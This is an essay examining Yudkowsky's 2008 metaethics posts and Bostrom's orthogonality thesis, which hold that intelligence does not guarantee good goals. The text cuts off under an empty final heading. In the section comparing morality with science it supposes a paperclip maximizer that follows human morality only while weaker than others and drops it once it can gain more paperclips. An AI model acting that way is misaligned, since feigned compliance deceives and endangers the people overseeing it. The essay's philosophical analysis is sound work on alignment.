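# Moral truth without universally compelling arguments: Yudkowsky's 2008 metaethics and the orthogonality debate

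## The 2008 debate and the terms it uses

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how they connect with people's motives. Research on artificial intelligence has given one of these questions a new form by asking whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would find moral truths, if there are any, and obey them. In the summer of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), took up this question in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that there are moral truths, but that a machine would obey them only if its makers had built it to care about them.

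Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the claim at the centre of the debate the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it can have, so a superintelligence could want above all to count the grains of sand on one beach, or to make paperclips. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that it could still be hard to give a superintelligence the goal one wants it to have.

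*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* credits the orthogonality thesis to Bostrom and introduces it with human cases, in which high intelligence seems to have had little effect on people's ethics. These cases are suggestive at best, because on Bostrom's own picture all human minds sit in one small cluster within the space of possible minds.

Some moral realists object that a superintelligence would not pursue just any goal. If certain acts really are wrong, they say, a mind much better at reasoning than ours would discover this, as it would discover other truths. They add that a rational agent that understands an act to be wrong has reason not to do it, and acts on its reasons.

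### Realism, relativism and their rivals

One remark is enough to distinguish several theories. Suppose a train is approaching a child tied to the rails, and somebody says, "It is wrong to leave her there."

A moral cognitivist thinks that the speaker has stated a belief, which is true or false just as "The train is late" is. Non-cognitivists think instead that a moral judgement expresses an emotion or a prescription, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* explains, so the remark is closer to "Get her off!", which is neither true nor false. Error theorists agree with the cognitivists about meaning but think that all such beliefs are mistaken. For them the remark is false because nothing is morally wrong, just as "A witch soured the milk" is false because there are no witches.

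Minimal realism is the view that some moral claims are true, whatever makes them true. A minimal realist can say that it is wrong to leave the child tied up without claiming anything more. Robust realists also hold that leaving her would still be wrong if every human being came to approve of it, and that a rational Martian passing by would have a reason to untie her. The philosopher David Enoch argues for normative properties of this robust kind. *Ethics Without Errors*, an academic text on error theory, distinguishes his argument from its own, weaker case against that theory.

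For a relativist, the remark is true or false only by the standard of some person or society. It could be true by the standard of the villagers who run to help and false by that of a sect that means the child as a sacrifice. A relativist can accept minimal realism, which leaves open what makes moral claims true, but cannot accept robust realism. Yudkowsky's post *2-Place and 1-Place Words* offers a way to explain the difference. Its example is the old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist has treated sexiness as a function with one input, the woman, but it also depends on the admirer, and the monster might not find her attractive. A relativist thinks that "wrong" hides a second input in the same way. Critics dispute whether Yudkowsky thinks so too.

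The last two terms, motivational internalism and motivational externalism, concern whether sincere moral judgments always motivate. Suppose a bystander replies, "Yes, it is wrong to leave her," but feels no inclination to help. According to motivational internalism, he cannot be sincere, because anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Motivational externalism is the view that a person can sincerely make such a judgment without being moved at all, so the bystander may mean what he says.

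A moral internalist has to reject Yudkowsky's version of the orthogonality thesis but can accept Bostrom's. Yudkowsky gave his version in a list of statements that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered. It holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that AIs are not automatically nice, and it ends with the words "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed about the niceness but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Bostrom notes that his thesis would be supported by David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rely on that view. Even if internalists are right that moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a machine might be superb at means-ends reasoning and lack the faculty needed to comprehend those facts.

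People label the 2008 position differently depending on what they mean by "realism". The metaethics entry on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the posts, describes Yudkowsky as loosely a moral cognitivist and not a moral realist, on the grounds that he denies that moral sentences refer to facts about the world. But by the definitions above he is a minimal realist, because he thinks that some moral claims are true.

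### An AI left free to find morality

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued the other side against Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for people interested in radical future technologies. Yudkowsky wrote that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, we can rely on the minds that come after the Singularity (the point at which machines overtake human intelligence) to follow the same reasoning. Bostrom was not at all certain, and pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a superintelligence should perhaps be able to recognise good and bad but might not act on that knowledge, so its builders should give it strong moral drives.

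Yudkowsky (1998), in his reply of 6 December, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers should have the AI look for correct answers, "not a particular set of answers", because the values they wrote in might be mistaken or might conflict. A machine ordered to preserve human beings, with too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive forever and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom. When Bostrom said that we would in any case want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to us, Yudkowsky answered that making sure of this would be immoral.

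He was less certain than this suggests. He had conceded that if the new minds turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and he could see no way of finding out "short of trying it". He hoped that a mind searching for correct answers would converge on them, but he had no argument that it must then act on what it found, which was the point Bostrom had raised.

Yudkowsky later told the story against himself in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a post that he held back until the metaethics series was over. He calls his younger self "Eliezer1997" and reconstructs an argument that building a superintelligence had to be the right thing to do. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *V(a)* be the value of an action *a* if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

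*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is the same whatever we do, so it cannot affect which action is best, and we may as well assume that life has a meaning. People have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without settling the question, so we need a superintelligence to settle it. Anyone who warns that the machine would wipe out humanity must be claiming either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, in which case there is no objection left to building it.

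The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes, but the dilemma at the end leaves out the case that ought to worry us most, in which there is a right thing to do and the machine does something else. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that Eliezer1997 missed this case because he took "should" to be a sort of pure compellingness that binds any mind that derives it. He never noticed that he was also assuming that what humans mean by "right" is a logic able to compel an arbitrary mind. The 2008 position gives up that assumption but keeps the idea that "right" refers to something. The reconstruction deserves some caution as evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in the 1990s, since he distrusts his own memory and declines to reread his old writings. The 1998 message is better evidence, and it shows that he had at least noticed that the machine might not be moral.

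### Why Friendly AI made the question practical

Much of a superintelligence's design depends on whether moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it, so the question is pressing for anyone who means to build one, though it may be less so for a philosopher. If any sufficiently intelligent machine will discover what is right and do it, nobody needs to give it good goals, and trying to do so can only interfere. If not, the way it is built will determine its goals.

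Yudkowsky had come to hold the second view by the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), which described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) addressed Friendliness itself, the objective that the designers should aim for. He therefore needed an account of what "good" means that a programmer could use and that did not rely on the machine to supply the goodness.

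He also kept meeting people who thought the problem was easy. Some proposed one simple goal that they thought would make everything turn out well, a mistake he discusses in *Fake Utility Functions*. Others made what he considered a worse mistake, believing that no one has to program morality into an AI because any AI is bound to conclude it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a milder form of this second mistake, the hope that an AI created perfectly free, with no flawed humans to constrain it, will arrive at virtue by itself. He lists "Eliezer1996" among those who have held this hope.

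A reader defended that hope in the comments. He proposed giving the AI a great deal of knowledge about what people think is right and wrong and letting it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running when it made that judgement, and where that code had come from. The reader replied that if we already knew what the code was, the AI would not be smarter than we are. The code might come from other code, shaped by data from the world, and trace back to a programmer only by a route that no human could follow. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that programmers must foresee the AI's moral conclusions, but it does not show that the process would end in morality, which is what Yudkowsky's question was about.

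### The posts of June to August 2008

LessWrong's index to the series, *Metaethics Sequence*, lists 38 posts and dates most of the material between 20 June and 22 August 2008. The first post, "Heading Toward Morality", announced the topic, and at least one reader took it to promise a morality as unarguable as a theorem of probability. Yudkowsky told him in the comments at Overcoming Bias not to expect that. He said nobody would start from the raw structure of the universe and end up with "save children from a burning orphanage", because we know where that concern comes from, and it isn't low-level physics.

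Yudkowsky then spent five weeks preparing the ground for *The Meaning of Right*, the central statement of the theory. The philosopher Toby Ord afterwards summarized it as the view that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why. The table lists the main posts and their dates. The dates come from GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, except for the first and last, which come from other listings of the series.

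| Date (2008) | Post | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Heading Toward Morality | Morality is where the previous months' posts have been leading |
| 26 June | *No Universally Compelling Arguments* | For every argument there is some possible mind that does not accept it |
| 27 June | *2-Place and 1-Place Words* | Some apparent properties of things also depend on who is judging |
| 30 June | The Moral Void | People could choose to help others even if there were no morality |
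| 1 July | Created Already In Motion | Arguments affect only a mind that already moves from premises to conclusions |
| 5–6 July | Is Morality Preference? and Is Morality Given? | Two dialogues test the ideas that morality is just what people want and that it is a fact independent of them |
| 8 July | Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom | We can examine our basic standards only by using the standards we have |
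| 17 July | The Gift We Give To Tomorrow | Natural selection, itself without morals, produced creatures that love |
| 18 July | Could Anything Be Right? | Someone who throws out every moral intuition has nothing left to find morality with |
| 26 July | Does Your Morality Care What You Think? | Would murder become right if everyone thought it right? |
| 29 July | *The Meaning of Right* | "Should" stands for a huge computation over many human values |
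| 8 August | *Morality as Fixed Computation* | "Right" names a fixed question, which is not "What do I want?" |
| 10 August | Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps | A fable about creatures that care only about the sizes of heaps of pebbles |
| 10 August | Moral Error and Moral Disagreement | How people can be wrong about morality, and when two minds really disagree about it |
| 12 August | Abstracted Idealized Dynamics | The computation is an abstract ideal, which an actual brain can fail to carry out |

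The position in these posts consists of three claims. Moral claims are true or false. The standard that makes them so is fixed, so murder would still be wrong even if everyone woke tomorrow with a taste for it. Whether a mind cares about that standard is contingent on how evolution or a programmer happened to put that mind together.

Non-cognitivists reject the first claim. Error theorists can accept it as worded, but add that the beliefs in question are never true. Relativists challenge the second claim, and did so immediately in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. A reader objected there that a standard may be fixed for each person without any one person's standard being more correct than another's, and Ord agreed that such a view is usually called moral relativism or, more technically, anti-realism. Realists who expect a superintelligence to be good have to deny the third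 claim. But a robust realist who is also an externalist can accept that a paperclip maximizer might know what is right and not care, and will disagree with Yudkowsky about whether it still has a reason to stop.

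## Why no argument would persuade every possible mind

According to the 2008 position, a mind cares about morality only if evolution or a programmer happened to build it that way, so some minds could hear the best moral argument there is and go on exactly as before. Yudkowsky defended this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* with a much more general claim. He thinks that for any argument, whether about murder or the colour of the sky, there is a possible mind that does not accept it. A universally compelling argument would be one that every possible mind would accept or act on once it had understood it, and he thinks there are none.

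Yudkowsky gives two independent reasons why no argument would persuade every possible mind. One is based on the number of possible minds. The other, which is much better, is a method for building a mind that disagrees.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky considers the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A bit has two possible values, so there are roughly two to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. It therefore looks almost certain that at least one mind would reject any given argument.

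But a large number of chances tells us nothing until we know how good each chance is. Suppose there are *N* minds and that each of them, independently of the rest, has a small probability *p* of rejecting the argument. The probability that they all accept it is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ *e*⁻ᵖᴺ.

The chance that the universal claim is true depends on *pN*, the number of dissenters we should expect. If *p* is 1/*N*, we should expect one, and the formula gives a chance of 1/*e*, or about 37%, whether there are a thousand minds or two to the trillionth. The chance rises to about 90% if *p* is ten times smaller than that, and falls to about one in 22,000 if *p* is ten times larger.

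A defender of Yudkowsky can fairly say that when *N* has 300 billion digits, 1/*N* is tiny. If *p*, the chance that a randomly picked mind rejects the argument, were even one in a billion billion, the universal claim would fail. It can hold only if something about minds as such makes *p* zero, or as good as zero. That is true, but believers in universally compelling arguments already suppose that something does. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* offered a parallel from arithmetic. The claim that all the numbers from one to a trillion are positive has a trillion chances to be false, yet it holds for every number. Perhaps, he suggested, the definition of a mind restricts the possibilities in a similar way. It does so in trivial cases, since every mind in Yudkowsky's class needs at most a trillion bits to specify.

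The assumption of independence is no safer. If all minds that can follow an argument must share some machinery, and the argument works on that machinery, they will accept or reject it together. In the extreme case, the probability that they all accept it is 1 − *p*, regardless of *N*. Somebody who puts *p* at 1% should then be 99% confident that there are no dissenters. We also don't know how large *N* is, because most strings of a trillion bits don't specify anything that thinks. Another commenter recalled that the leading AI researchers once expected to find minds among systems built on Boolean symbolic logic, a very large space that he believed contained none.

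Yudkowsky writes only that the count of possible minds "would seem to argue" for his conclusion. The count is a good reason not to assume that every mind would find an argument irresistible just because we do. But a realist who believes she has some further reason to think every mind would be persuaded can ignore the count. Similarly, only one in a million of the whole numbers up to a trillion is a perfect square, but this gives us no reason to doubt that 49 is one.

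### The little grey man

The constructive argument does not depend on probabilities. Minds are physical systems, so a mind's assent to an argument is a physical event. In Yudkowsky's example, a transistor outputs +3 volts at time *T* to indicate assent. We can design a second system that is identical except for a trapdoor under the transistor. At time *T*, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates non-assent. The second system has heard the same argument and gone through the same steps, but it does not agree. This breaks no law of physics, because the man is there as a result of how we built the system.

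A single exception refutes a claim about all minds, so it doesn't matter how rare dissenting minds are, whether minds resemble one another, or how many bit strings specify nothing. No argument is exempt, because the recipe starts from the argument itself. Whatever causes a mind to assent, the designer adds something to reverse that assent. The recipe therefore produces a dissenting mind for every argument. This is enough to show that no argument would persuade every possible mind, even if no single mind rejects all arguments.

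To persuade every possible mind, an argument would need what Yudkowsky calls a little blue woman, who appears in the system without anyone having built her in and strangles the little grey man who makes the mind reject the argument. One reader asked how the two differed and whether the blue woman could also have a legitimate cause. She could in any particular machine, and we are free to build one that contains both. But a universally compelling argument would need her in every machine, including those designed without her.

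Yudkowsky thinks people who resist this conclusion are imagining a ghost in the machine. They think of programming a computer as rather like instructing a servant, who can look over the instructions, decide they are unreasonable and hand them back. If AIs were like that, a really good argument could persuade whoever was reading the code, whatever the code said. But an AI can only review its instructions by running its code, even if its makers want it to inspect its own program and raise objections. Yudkowsky writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". The word "compelling", like "sexy", has a hidden second input, which in this case is the mind considering the argument.

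The argument's weak point is its assumption that the altered system is still a mind that has understood what it heard. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* imagined a computer upload of himself attached to a voice-recognition device that resets the upload to an earlier state whenever somebody asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the upload a mind, but not the upload and device together, because the device interferes from outside. The little grey man seems to interfere in the same way. He changes only one voltage, and the rest of the system may carry on as if it had agreed. If the system says "no" but makes all its plans on the assumption of "yes", it has hardly rejected the argument.

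This is a good objection to the single-transistor example, but the designer can also change what the system remembers concluding, what it infers from that, and what it does next. After enough of these changes, no convinced mind remains inside for the device to obstruct. It is also hard to justify counting the parts that produce agreement as the mind and the parts that prevent it as attachments. The parts of our brains that make us agree with good arguments came from natural selection and upbringing, which are causes like any other.

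A few very simple arguments may persuade every mind that understands them. If somebody accepts that it is cold and wet but sees no reason to accept that it is cold, we would conclude that he doesn't know what "and" means. A universally compelling argument has to persuade only the minds that understand it, so this inference might qualify, since any system altered enough to reject it would no longer understand it. Yudkowsky's claim that no argument would persuade every possible mind would then be slightly too strong. The exception doesn't help moral realists much, because they would have to show that someone unmoved by "It is wrong to leave her there" has failed to understand the sentence. That is a version of motivational internalism, which is itself in dispute.

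Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade any neurologically intact human. A reader asked what more anyone could want. Such arguments may be enough between people, but they rely on features that human brains share, and a machine may have none of those features.

### Only rational minds

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky had refuted something nobody believes. One wrote that we meet irrational minds every day, so nobody could suppose that an argument would convince every mind. The view worth discussing is that some arguments would convince "any sufficiently rational mind". Another reader replied that few people claim more than this, but most argue as though they did. He may be right about how people argue, but his reply doesn't address the more careful view.

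The restriction has a long history. Immanuel Kant, whom one commenter took to be Yudkowsky's real opponent, held that reason itself leads to a supreme moral law, the categorical imperative, which anyone who could reason well enough would recognise. The little grey man would not have troubled Kant, because Kant was concerned with what a mind is committed to rather than what will persuade it. A mind is committed to a conclusion if it cannot reject it without some fault in its reasoning, even if it never accepts it. The constructive argument is only about persuasion, so it leaves open whether some moral argument commits every mind.

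The realist must then explain what fault a dissenting mind has. If she calls it irrational just because it rejects the moral argument, her reply is empty, and anyone could use it. Someone who values paperclips could say that a mind is fully rational only if it wants paperclips, and then claim that all fully rational minds agree with him. The realist must identify a fault in the dissenter without appealing to morality.

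One commenter proposed "lack of Dutch-bookability" as a replacement for the word "correct", and it would also work as a test for this purpose. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives both rain and no rain tomorrow a probability of 60% will think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar whatever the weather. We can show him that something is wrong with his beliefs without preaching to him.

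A paperclip maximizer can pass this test. Its probabilities can fit together, and it can rank outcomes consistently by the number of paperclips in them. People usually have other standards in mind too when they call someone rational, such as drawing valid conclusions, attending to the evidence and choosing means that work. These standards govern how beliefs should fit with one another and with the world, and how means should fit ends, but they don't determine which ends to have.

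Some commenters on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* still try to derive goals from these standards. One reader assumed that morals follow from game theory, as efficient wing shapes follow from Newtonian mechanics. Another replied with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Betrayal is the best strategy only for someone who already wants a short sentence, just as an efficient wing shape is best only for someone who wants to fly.

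One commenter made the bolder suggestion that an AI with general understanding would automatically understand ethics too. He thought the brain checks "murder is wrong" with the same machinery it uses to check a multiplication, and that an AI built in imitation of us would do the same. His example of a correct multiplication was that 6 times 7 is 49, which he soon corrected to 42. He could correct it because anyone can check the product by laying out six rows of seven and counting, without relying on a feeling of correctness. It is not clear what an AI would count to check that murder is wrong. As another reader pointed out, people who could build an AI that says murder is wrong could also build an equally intelligent one that says the opposite.

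Another way to narrow the class of minds is to consider only those that could function in the real world, without requiring them to be rational. One commenter thought that sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than people do, because the world puts many restrictions on a mind that has to look after itself, and more on one that has to compete with others. A later commenter, writing with modern machine learning in mind, argued that any AI able to carry out general tasks will need an accurate model of its surroundings. Given plenty of evidence that the sky is blue, the AI will come to believe this. Both commenters define the class by what its members can do, so they avoid the charge of emptiness, and they may well be right about the machines people are likely to build. The example of the little grey man shows only what is possible. But the later commenter claimed no more than agreement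 about facts. He wrote that such an AI would know what people value, but that this alone would not align it with them.

A Kantian could still maintain that the paperclip maximizer contradicts itself at some deeper level. Nobody can rule out such a proof in advance, but it won't be easy to find. Kant's best-known test is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle, and the paperclip maximizer would want everyone to make paperclips. Kant also tells us to treat rational beings as ends and never merely as means, which the paperclip maximizer fails to do, but the Kantian would still need an argument that this failure is a mistake in reasoning as well as wicked.

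### The Tortoise and the rock

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* begins with people who are troubled by the idea that no argument persuades every mind. They feel that if someone could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, its blueness must be a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky thinks they confuse being true with being able to convince everyone. The little grey man will reject a theorem as readily as a moral argument, but the theorem is still true. So the constructive argument cannot refute moral realism, though people have sometimes used it that way, because the same reasoning would also refute arithmetic.

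In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky makes the case for logic with the help of Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, who was also a mathematician. In Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise puts forward a step from Euclid, which amounts to this:

- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.
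- (Z) Those two sides match one another.

The Tortoise asks whether a reader might accept A and B but not accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles admits that this is possible and asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical as a further premise, C. The Tortoise does, but still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and after D he will need another premise. Epoché Magazine's *What's Wrong with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise* distinguishes two points in the story. The Tortoise first suggests that nothing compels us to accept Z until we have accepted C. He then makes the more damaging point by showing that nothing compels us to accept Z even after we have accepted C.

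Yudkowsky argues that Achilles keeps giving the Tortoise more beliefs when it needs a process. A mind that believes X, and believes that if X then Y, needs a process that adds Y to its beliefs. He calls this process a dynamic and distinguishes it from anything a mind stores in memory. A rock has no such dynamic, so it would never reach a conclusion, however many premises we gave it. A mind therefore has to be "created already in motion".

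One reader of *Created Already In Motion* thought the Tortoise could begin again. He could grant that his mind contains the dynamic, then ask whether it needs a second dynamic to make it run the first. The reply was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things". Unlike an instruction, which someone has to carry out, a dynamic is a process that is already running. The same reader aptly concluded that rules of inference are machines into which we feed axioms, and that we can't make the machine by feeding in more axioms.

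Yudkowsky then turns from belief to action, using the nonsense word "fuzzle". A mind might believe that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and also that there is a toddler on the tracks. It can infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing, unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its actions. Telling it that acting on fuzzle beliefs is itself fuzzle would not help, nor would proving that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it, unless the mind already tends to do what is fuzzle or to rewrite itself to become more fuzzle.

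"Fuzzle" stands in for "right", but a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's description fits "chosen" just as well. Anything a system decides to do goes to its action system, whether it is rescuing a toddler or eating lunch. So the example shows that a belief produces action only if some machinery connects the two. Explaining what distinguishes moral beliefs from other beliefs requires a separate account.

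A commenter on the earlier post proposed a principle that he thought any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt if it had no other goals: increase your ability to think about morality. He reasoned that thinking better would help with whatever the AI later came to value, so the argument seems to require no prior values. He did not offer this as a safe design, since an AI that followed it might turn us all into efficient brains. But the argument would move only an AI that already treated the lack of a goal as a problem and preferred preparing for future goals to doing nothing. The commenter half conceded this when he said that an AI whose decision process produces no goals "should be designed to think harder", since an AI that nobody designed in this way would do nothing.

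None of this makes the Tortoise right. If Z follows from A and B, he committed himself to Z when he accepted them, whatever he goes on to say about C. Anyone who accepts A and B and denies Z has at least one false belief, though we may be unable to make the Tortoise see this. Yudkowsky wants the same to hold for morality, so that a moral claim can be true even if some minds can't be persuaded of it. A robust realist will welcome this too, because she thinks the paperclip maximizer is in the Tortoise's position.

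### Judging induction by induction

Learning from experience raises the same difficulty. Bayesians start with a prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence, and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives the example of drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, so the probability that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Yudkowsky says he can produce another mind that follows the Bayesian rule just as faithfully and arrives at 2/7.

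Such a mind needs only a prior belief that the barrel began with six red balls and six white, and that nobody puts them back. After the five draws, it would expect two of the seven remaining balls to be red. This belief is sensible for some barrels but not others, and we can't work out which barrel we have from the rule for revising beliefs alone. Some priors prevent learning altogether. A mind that is certain each ball independently had a one in four chance of being red will give the next ball a 1/4 probability of being red, whether it has seen three reds in a row or three million.

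Yudkowsky says that many philosophers conclude Bayesian reasoning is arbitrary, because with the right prior one can reach any conclusion. He replies that they are still hoping to convince an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness", who begins with no assumptions and accepts only what we can prove to him. No such student exists, because a mind without any assumptions or any way of moving from one thought to the next would be a rock.

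Yudkowsky's post Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom describes creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep reasoning in a way that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked for them before, which by their standards is an excellent reason. Our own defence of induction is circular in the same way. We trust induction because it has worked in the past, and we take its past success as evidence about the future only because we already trust induction.

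Yudkowsky accepts that examining our ways of thinking is circular, since we have to use the minds we have, but he denies that this puts them beyond criticism. People have learned by ordinary observation that their memories mislead them and that they see patterns in random numbers, and have corrected for it.

A critic in the comments on *Created Already In Motion* objected that we may have to start somewhere, but that doesn't mean we are starting in the right place. A reader of the companion post asked how somebody who reasons from unproved assumptions is any better off than a religious believer who relies entirely on faith. Yudkowsky can't answer these critics from neutral ground, because on his view there isn't any. He can say that some circular justifications are harder to complete than others. Induction passed a test it could have failed, since in a world so erratic that nothing ever happened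 as it had before, induction would have led us to give it up. The creatures' method can pass its own test only by having failed every time, which most of us will find less impressive, though most of us are judging it by induction.

Moral reflection has a similar structure. People have used their sense of fairness to criticise institutions they had accepted, such as slavery, and have used one part of that sense to correct another. If a paperclip maximizer examined its goal in the same way, it would ask how many paperclips would result from keeping the goal, and would conclude that the goal was very good. We can at least point to the miserable record of creatures who reject induction, but the paperclip maximizer has no such record of failure.

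### Where the comparison with science gives out

Suppose that four fifths of the balls in a barrel are red and the rest are white, that someone puts each ball back after drawing it, and that each correct guess of the next colour wins a paperclip. A mind that learns from experience will soon guess red every time and win about 800 paperclips over a thousand draws. A mind that expects the opposite of what it has seen will guess white and win about 200. If both want paperclips, the second has failed by its own standard. A third mind that learns as well as the first but is indifferent to morality will also win about 800. Stealing the barrel would not reduce its winnings, so its indifference to morality is not a failure by that standard.

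The second mind may not admit its mistake, because it may take 800 failures as a promising sign. So this argument for induction is not universally compelling, and Yudkowsky's general claim stands. But a mind that rejects induction does have a defect, since it defeats its own purposes in any reasonably regular world. A mind that rejected the simplest rules of logic across the board could hardly have purposes, because it could never get from "Bending this wire would make a paperclip" to bending the wire. A mind can ignore morality, however, without defeating any of its purposes.

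One reply is that a belief can be false even if it never harms the mind that holds it. Imagine a mind that manages very well in the world but cannot be argued out of its belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old. The belief may never get in its way, but it is still false, and the existence of such a mind gives geologists no reason to doubt their results. On this view, the existence of paperclip maximizers likewise gives us no reason to doubt that murder is wrong.

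A mind that no argument could persuade of the Earth's age shouldn't make us doubt how old the Earth is, and to that extent Yudkowsky's comparison with morality works. But that mind has a false belief, and the paperclip maximizer, as he describes it, need not have one. It can know how old the Earth is, how much its victims suffer and what human beings mean by "wrong", and still go on making paperclips. Its disagreement with us may come from not caring about something rather than from missing a fact.

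We can also expect more agreement about physics than about morality. Minds with very different goals can use the same physics, because building either a hospital or a paperclip factory requires knowing how much weight a beam will bear. Minds that are good at learning will therefore tend to arrive at roughly the same physics, whatever their goals. Moral views don't have this general usefulness. A paperclip maximizer living among more powerful beings might find it useful to know their morality and even to follow it, but it would stop following it as soon as it could make more paperclips without it.

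All of this favours the orthogonality thesis. The strongest reason to expect intelligent minds to converge on the facts is that factual mistakes hinder almost any goal, and this reason does not apply to the choice of final goals. A robust realist may object that judging the paperclip maximizer by its own goals begs the question, because she thinks it also falls short of a standard that binds it whatever it wants. The barrel example does not refute her. But she can hold this view and still agree that the paperclip maximizer is possible and that it wins its 800 paperclips, which is all the orthogonality thesis needs from the example.

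The same difference makes the comparison a weaker defence of moral objectivity than it first appears. The comparison does remove one objection, since failing to persuade every mind counts no more against moral truth than against geology. But we also have positive grounds for thinking there are geological facts, such as the agreement between different methods of dating rocks and successful predictions about where to find oil. The lack of a universally compelling argument provides no such grounds for morality, so for those Yudkowsky has to rely on his account of what the word "right" refers to.

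## "Right" as the name of a fixed computation

If a moral claim can be true while some minds ignore it, the word "right" has to refer to something. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky proposes that it refers to a computation, a procedure that takes a situation and returns a verdict on what to do. The procedure is too long for anyone to write out, and the people who use it cannot see most of it. He reaches this view by first asking how a brain comes to label acts "right", a question for cognitive science, and then asking what the label stands for.

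### Working back from the child

A train is heading for a child strapped to the tracks, and a switch would stop it. If we should flip the switch, then we should pull a string that flips it, and press a button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky describes this as value flowing backward, from outcomes to the acts that cause them. He never thought of doubting this principle, even in the years when he was ready to doubt that human life had any value. The principle applies only when all else is equal, so someone who refuses to press the button because it would also electrocute a bystander has not rejected it.

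Value can't come only from other value, though. We press the button to save the child, but we can still ask why we should save her. If we say that she might become a great scientist, somebody will ask what is good about scientists. A general rule that it is better for children to live doesn't help, because we can ask where we got the rule.

Yudkowsky then imagines building a machine to save children. It works forward from its available actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also works backward from situations in which the child lives and marks whatever leads to them, such as the stopped train, the flipped switch, the pulled string and the pressed button. He calls this second mark "leads-to-child-living". When the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out. For this machine, "should" stands only for "leads to the child living".

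Whether an act deserves the mark does not depend on what the machine does. Suppose the machine could save the child either by jumping in the air or by stomping its left foot, and it stomps. Jumping would still have saved her.

Unlike this machine, people treat rightness as a property and reason about it as they do about other properties. For example, a hunter who found it a good idea to take a waterskin on three hunts concludes that it is a good idea in general, and takes one on later hunts without working it out again. This may look like a mistake, because it treats something our minds produce as if it existed outside them.

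Yudkowsky answers with an example from arithmetic. Suppose our brains automatically showed us the remainder when the number of things in a group is divided by five. A group of 17 apples would have the same look as a group of 2 or 7, and people who had never learned to count might have five words for the five looks. They would be wrong to think of the look as a physical attribute, like electric charge, but they could still correctly say that 17 apples had the look of 2 and not the look of 3. Yudkowsky's later post *By Which It May Be Judged* has a simpler version. The product of a heap of two apples and a heap of three is six, though we could grind up the whole universe without finding a six in it.

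These examples show that a property can be real enough to make statements true without being a basic part of physics. They don't show that rightness is such a property, and they leave out the difficulty that worries relativists. If half the population saw remainders after division by five and the other half saw remainders after division by seven, the first group would see 17 apples as 2 and the second would see them as 3. Neither group would be mistaken, but they would need different words for what they saw.

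The computation behind "right" is far larger for a human than for the machine. Yudkowsky gives only the first few questions in it: whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. The computation also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if she heard them. Her present values therefore only approximate the standard, and she can be wrong about what is right even if she is not mistaken about her present feelings.

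### What a pill can change

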